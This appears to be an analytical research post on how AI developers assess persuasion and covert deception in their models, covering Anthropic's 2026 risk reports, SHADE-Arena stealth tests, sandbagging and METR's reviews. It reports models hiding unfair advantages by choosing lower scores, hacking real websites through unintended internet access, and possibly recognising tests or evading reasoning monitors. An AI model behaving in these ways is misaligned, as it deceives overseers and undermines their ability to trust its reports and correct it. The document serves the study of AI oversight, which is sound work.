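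The studies also help explain why fine-tuning did so little in the persuasion experiment. Models instructed to persuade were probably already using most of their ability, so fine-tuning had little to recover. A model that deliberately fails a deception test is more like a password-locked one, with hidden ability that fine-tuning might recover. Adler's case for task-specific fine-tuning is therefore strongest where a developer can't rule out sandbagging, even though his argument about misuse fits persuasion more naturally.

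### The gain that would have changed a rating

OpenAI's only published marker for a High persuasion score was the 95th percentile. The earlier calculation for o1 assumed a score of 85 and ratings that follow bell curves of equal width. Under those assumptions, the average o1 reply is rated about 1.47 standard deviations above the average human reply. A score of 95 requires a gap of 2.33 standard deviations, which is 59% larger.

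The persuasion experiments measured a model's whole effect on opinion, not its lead over people. To convert one into the other:

gain needed in the whole effect = 0.59 × (1 − human effect / model effect)

In the 2026 study, ordinary people had about 36% of the AI's effect and elite debaters about 64%. If the human writers in OpenAI's test had half of o1's effect, o1 would have needed a gain of about 30%. The measured gains would have changed its score roughly like this:

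| Method | Measured gain | o1's percentile, starting from 85 |
|---|---|---|
| Trained judge, commercial models | 6% | 88 |
| Facts prompt instead of the plain one | 27% | 94 |
| Trained judge, small Llama | 51% | 98 |

These figures are only a guide, because Hackenburg and colleagues didn't test o1, and a method that works in conversation may do less for a single reply. OpenAI may also have used a better prompt than the plain one, which would leave less to gain.

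Still, no study shows that training a frontier model to persuade made it 30% more persuasive. GPT-4.5 was 48% more persuasive with the facts prompt than with the other seven, though some of those did worse than just asking it to be persuasive. If anything could have overturned OpenAI's Medium rating for o1, it was probably a better prompt, which any customer could have written.

Even a score above 95 would not have shown that a model met OpenAI's definition of High. Temporarily shifting a paid volunteer's opinion by 16 points falls well short of the "country-wide change agent" in that definition. Nobody outside Google can do a similar calculation for Gemini 3 Pro, because Google has not published a number for its manipulation threshold.

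For deception, even a rough calculation like the one for o1 isn't possible, because none of these studies measured how much training would raise a frontier model's score on a test such as Google's stealth challenges.

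## Anthropic's 2026 reports: can its models deceive without being noticed?

Several times a year, Anthropic assesses whether its Claude models could deceive or sabotage the company without anyone noticing. Throughout 2026 it concluded that they probably couldn't, at least not reliably. It described in detail how it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released to a few customers in April. It optimized the prompts for one test and tried a version of the model that refused less often. But it did not fine-tune the model for the task, and it could not rule out that the model had failed on purpose.

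In METR's October review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But they also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". This criticism is directly about deception but has little to do with persuasion, because the report covers only misalignment, automated AI research, and chemical and biological weapons.

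### What Anthropic concluded

In a pilot report on Claude Opus 4, Anthropic (2025) listed "Weak Deception Capabilities on Complex Tasks" among its key claims. It made similar claims about stronger models in 2026:

| Date | Main models | Ability to deceive covertly | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Claude Opus 4.6 | Unable to undermine Anthropic's alignment assessment | Very low |
| April | Claude Mythos Preview | Perhaps better than Opus 4.6, but "still low in absolute terms" | Very low, but higher than before |
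| August | Claude Mythos 5 and "Model 2" | Unlikely to be strong | Low |
| November | Claude Mythos 5.2 | Stronger, but not enough to overturn the argument | Low |

The February claim comes from Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report*, the April claim from its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) and the August claim from its *Risk Report* (2026). An alignment assessment is Anthropic's main check for harmful aims or habits in a new model. Model 2 is a more capable model that Anthropic uses only internally.

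SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns* (2026) reports that Anthropic blamed its worse rating in August on recent incidents in which its models had carried out cyberattacks during internal tests. The rating did not come from a new deception test. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Risk Report* that Anthropic thought its individual claims still pointed to very low risk, but chose "low" because it had become less certain.

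Anthropic's argument in April has two parts. A model does harm only if it tries to and succeeds, so

risk = chance of a harmful attempt × chance that the attempt succeeds

Tests of covert skill affect estimates of both the chance that a model attempts harm and the chance that it succeeds. A model good at hiding could conceal its aims from the alignment assessment and its actions from monitoring. Suppose a company puts the two chances at 1% and 5%. If the model is better at hiding than its tests suggest, and both figures should be four times higher, the risk is 0.8% rather than 0.05%, or sixteen times as high. As Mowshowitz notes, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if the one about covert skill were false.

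Anthropic had also given up most other arguments that Mythos Preview was too weak to carry out sabotage. It thought the model might be able to do everything its sabotage scenarios required if it had enough computing time, was not monitored and could try again after failing. The only limits Anthropic still generally relied on were the model's unreliability and its difficulty in acting secretly.

### The tests behind the conclusion

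Claude models usually write out their reasoning before they act, and automated monitors can read it. Anthropic therefore asks whether a model can plan without writing the plan down, keep a secret while working, and recognise a good moment to act.

Two of its tests, SHADE-Arena and the unpublished Minimal-LinuxBench, give the model an ordinary task and a hidden side task. The model scores a "stealth success" if it completes the side task without being detected. On SHADE-Arena, Mythos Preview did this in about 3.8% of runs with long written reasoning, up from about 0% for earlier models. On Minimal-LinuxBench, it did slightly better or slightly worse than Claude Opus, depending on the setting.

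In another test, Anthropic gives the model a password to protect, and an AI investigator tries to extract it over a long conversation. No recent model could protect the password reliably. Opus 4.6 did best, ahead of the newer Mythos Preview. Mythos Preview also did worse than Opus 4.6 at taking a harmless action at a specified low rate, and no model could do this under realistic conditions.

The evidence about hidden planning comes largely from mathematics. When Anthropic replaced Mythos Preview's written reasoning with a paraphrase, the model solved problems just as well, so it was probably not using the exact wording to carry hidden meaning. Anthropic had reported a similar check for Opus 4.6, to which Mowshowitz objected in *Claude Opus 4.6* that a model has nothing to hide in a mathematics problem.

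Because of a technical error during training, the software that assigned rewards had access to Mythos Preview's reasoning in about 8% of reinforcement learning episodes. Anthropic doesn't know whether this affected how well the model keeps secrets in its reasoning.

One detected attempt can expose a saboteur, so a single-attempt score is a fairer measure of covert sabotage than of hacking, unless the model can choose when to act. To test whether it can, Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt only tasks where it was confident of succeeding unnoticed. With the best-performing prompt, the model attempted only one SHADE-Arena task and succeeded about 35% of the time. The same prompt lowered its success rate among attempts on Minimal-LinuxBench. Anthropic suggests that the SHADE-Arena result was a coincidence or that the odds of success are easier to judge there. One task is too little evidence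 to decide between these explanations, but an average over all tasks would underrate a model that could choose when to act.

### When a model recognises the test

Redwood Research argued in 2026 that assessments of this kind are less reliable than their presentation suggests, because models may recognise the tests, testers have plausibly failed to draw out the models' full abilities, and models might underperform on purpose. Anthropic's account of its tests contains evidence about all three problems.

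Recognising a test matters most when the tester wants to know what a model tends to do. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has harmful hidden aims. A harmless model passes the alignment assessment 99% of the time, and a harmful one that can't recognise tests passes 20% of the time. After a pass, the chance that the model is harmful is

0.05 × 0.20 / (0.05 × 0.20 + 0.95 × 0.99) ≈ 0.01

If the harmful model recognises every test and behaves well, it also passes 99% of the time. The chance that the model is harmful then stays at 5%, and the company has learned nothing from the assessment. Mowshowitz makes a similar objection to the August report. He thinks test recognition could undermine alignment assessments quite a bit in general, and much more if the model is dangerous.

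Anthropic's main answer is that it also monitors how its staff use the model for real work, where there is no test to recognise. This monitoring provides good evidence about ordinary behaviour, though Anthropic admits that real work may be less varied and less adversarial than its tests. The monitoring also depends on someone noticing misbehaviour. Mowshowitz notes that during one evaluation, models had unintended internet access 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic discovered this only when it later reviewed its records.

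Anthropic also repeated its behavioural tests while suppressing the internal signals in Mythos Preview that represent being in a test. The model became modestly more willing to cooperate with harmful instructions and misuse, but its tendency to deceive changed little. This makes it less likely that the model was behaving honestly only because it recognised the tests. However, Anthropic has no direct evidence that the method would expose such a model, and it did not use the method in its most realistic tests.

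Anthropic has separately tested its auditing methods four times by training a model to misbehave and checking whether the methods would find the problem. These tests give some idea of what the alignment assessment can miss. In the most recent one, the methods failed to detect a model that inserted bugs into code under particular conditions. Anthropic said those conditions did not occur in its current internal use, so a model with the same flaw would not yet have done harm there.

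In the covert-skill tests, it matters less by itself if the model recognizes that it is being tested, because Anthropic openly tells it to carry out the side task. A cooperative model would still do its best, so the score would fall only if the model deliberately held back.

### How hard Anthropic tried

A tester can underestimate even a fully cooperative model, and Anthropic has repeatedly admitted that it might be doing so. Its 2025 pilot report includes a caveat headed "We lack high confidence in our elicitation of these capabilities." In February 2026 it described Opus 4.6 as "under-elicited" on a test of how well the model could time rare harmful actions. According to Mowshowitz, the problem was serious enough to undermine Anthropic's confidence in the result, and the company had no alternative test. He would assume future models have the ability.

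For Mythos Preview, Anthropic describes these efforts on the side-task tests:

| Method | What Anthropic did | Effect on covert success |
|---|---|---|
| Better prompts | Optimized them for SHADE-Arena | No significant gain |
| Fewer refusals | Tested a variant trained to comply with harmful requests | Slightly worse than the main model |
| Task-specific fine-tuning | None | Unknown |

The first two results deserve some weight. Anthropic looked for prompts that raised both the overall success rate and the rate among runs where the model attempted the side task. The second rate helps separate lack of skill from lack of willingness, which many deception tests fail to do. The reduced-refusal variant makes it unlikely that ordinary refusals were holding the score down. Prompts made little difference here, which is useful to know because better prompts had raised scores in the persuasion experiments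 far more than fine-tuning the persuader did.

But Anthropic describes optimizing prompts only for SHADE-Arena, although it considers Minimal-LinuxBench closer to how its staff use the model. Optimizing prompts for Minimal-LinuxBench too would be an easy improvement. In its discussion of these tests, Anthropic also doesn't say which snapshot of Mythos Preview it tested or how many attempts the model made at each task.

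Some of the most worrying outside results may overstate how readily the later model would misbehave, because they came from early versions and Anthropic changed the model's training after problems in early internal use. For example, when an outside partner had an early version continue AI research that already contained small acts of sabotage, that version was more than twice as likely as Opus 4.6 to continue the sabotage. Apollo's results from an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4 may overstate the later model's misbehavior in the same way.

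The tests may also be too hard, because Anthropic puts the secret or the side task in the prompt, which may make the model more likely to mention it. A model with a hidden aim of its own would have no such text in its prompt. A low score could therefore partly reflect the test's design, and trying more prompts of the same kind would not fix that.

Anthropic gives a good reason for not fine-tuning the model on these tests. Rewarding it for escaping a monitor that reads its reasoning could teach it a skill it did not have, and produce what Anthropic calls "unrealistic overperformance". If a model failed even after such training, that would still be strong evidence that it lacked the skill. But if it succeeded, Anthropic would learn little about the original model and would have trained a model to hide its intentions.

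Anthropic suggests a better approach, which would work roughly like this:

1. Train a copy of the model to have a hidden goal, so that the tester doesn't need to mention it in the prompt.
2. Observe the copy doing realistic work, without artificial instructions about a side task.
3. Measure how well it keeps the goal secret.

This would make the test less artificial and harder to recognise. Anthropic already trains misaligned models to check its audits, so it has some of the experience needed. The result would still depend on whether a goal added by training behaves like one that arises by accident. A sensible first step would be to run the old and new tests on the same model and publish the difference, which would show roughly how much too low the old scores are.

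### When a model might fail on purpose

Anthropic's reduced-refusal variant addresses only one motive for sandbagging. A model might instead fail on purpose so that its developer thinks it is harmless. Anthropic could not rule this out for the side-task tests, partly because Mythos Preview can probably recognize them as tests and a model that was concealing something would obviously benefit from a poor score.

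Anthropic still thinks sandbagging is unlikely, because scores on the side-task tests have changed plausibly from one generation of models to the next. To fake that pattern, Mythos Preview would have had to score slightly higher than its predecessors but not suspiciously high, and probably do so without discussing the plan in its reasoning.

Some evidence points the other way. Anthropic was surprised that the older Opus 4.6 beat Mythos Preview at protecting a password and at taking rare actions. It found a more ordinary explanation for the password result. Mythos Preview did about as well as other models in most situations but was weaker against one kind of attack.

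A single transcript from an AI research test is harder to dismiss. Mythos Preview had several submissions with unfairly high scores and chose a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. It was hiding an unfair advantage rather than a dangerous skill, but it did lower its own score to influence what the testers would think. Anthropic was "moderately confident" that sandbagging had not undermined its tests, but less confident than for earlier models.

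For Opus 4.6, Anthropic had used another model to look for sandbagging and refusals in 1,000 randomly chosen transcripts from its dangerous-capability tests. They included runs by two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one. If a check of that size finds no cases, the true rate is below about

3 / 1,000 = 0.3%

with 95% confidence. But this limit applies only to sandbagging that the checking model can recognise. Mowshowitz doubted that developers could keep counting on models to reveal such plans in their visible reasoning.

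His doubt points to a circularity in Anthropic's case. The company thinks Mythos Preview would probably reveal a sandbagging plan in its reasoning because the model is bad at keeping secrets, but some of the evidence for that comes from tests it might be failing on purpose. The mathematics results help, since the model has no obvious reason to do badly on those. Fine-tuning would help more. Researchers have used it to recover abilities that they had trained models to hide, but Anthropic would first need a version of fine-tuning that doesn't teach the model to deceive.

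### METR's October review

Jurkovic and colleagues reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk from misaligned models was low as of July 2026. They called their review of the company's internal report "relatively lightweight". Anthropic removed nothing from it, and METR did not change its conclusions during Anthropic's checks before publication.

Their best guess was that Anthropic was right. They attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, they also thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

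METR can accept the conclusion and reject the argument for it without contradicting itself, and it had done so before, in a review about AI research rather than deception. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of its models automating research. METR said it would probably have disagreed on Anthropic's evidence alone, but it agreed because of what it had learned since the model's release, including from its own tests.

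An earlier review, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), agreed that the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, partly because the public had already been using the model for weeks. But METR thought several supporting claims needed more experiments.

No such evidence exists for Model 2, because Anthropic never released it. Outsiders judging its limits have to rely much more on Anthropic's tests and its staff's observations. Those staff use the model heavily and would notice many ordinary weaknesses, such as losing track of a long project. They are less likely to notice that it is good at deception, because they would not know when it had deceived them successfully.

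If limited capability is the main reason for thinking the risk is low, the capability tests have to be strong. Underestimating a model's skill would matter less if Anthropic's monitoring were excellent, but METR thought it was weaker than it looked. The published scores for Mythos Preview make it plausible that the model could not reliably sabotage Anthropic without detection. But they don't set a firm upper limit on its skill, because Anthropic did no task-specific fine-tuning and the tests differ from the sabotage it is worried about. METR was therefore fair to call the report inadequate for "confidently" ruling out misalignment, and its guess that the risk was low was also fair.

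### What Anthropic conceded and changed

Anthropic acknowledges much of this criticism in its own reports. In April it had only "moderate confidence" that monitoring would catch most kinds of sabotage. It gave three reasons: its tests did not closely match the real tasks, the secrets were in the prompts, and sandbagging remained possible without task-specific fine-tuning. The limitations it listed for its case in August included the possibility that models had stronger covert skills than it believed and recognised tests more often. Mowshowitz complained that Anthropic sometimes concedes an objection and then leaves its conclusion unchanged, but he thought its claim about covert skill was probably true for the time being.

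METR's review of the February sabotage report also led to revisions. Anthropic gave METR an amended version on 3 March, and METR (2026) expected the public text to be changed to match. The employee-like access that Anthropic announced in October should let METR examine more than a finished report. Outsiders could then, for example, check how Anthropic chose its prompts or propose a test using a model with a hidden goal.

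The new arrangement matters more now that the models are getting better at what these tests measure. In November, Anthropic reported that Mythos 5.2 had stronger covert skills than the models in the August report. It also accepted that the model's progress had weakened Anthropic's evidence from alignment assessments. It kept the "low" rating because it thought several other arguments supported it.

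Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, tentatively agreed with the rating but worried about how Anthropic reached it. The company compares each model with the last and asks whether the change is large enough to overturn its earlier argument. Several small changes could each pass that check even if together they overturned the argument. Anthropic could guard against this by deciding in advance what score on each test would make it give up the claim that its models lack strong covert skills.
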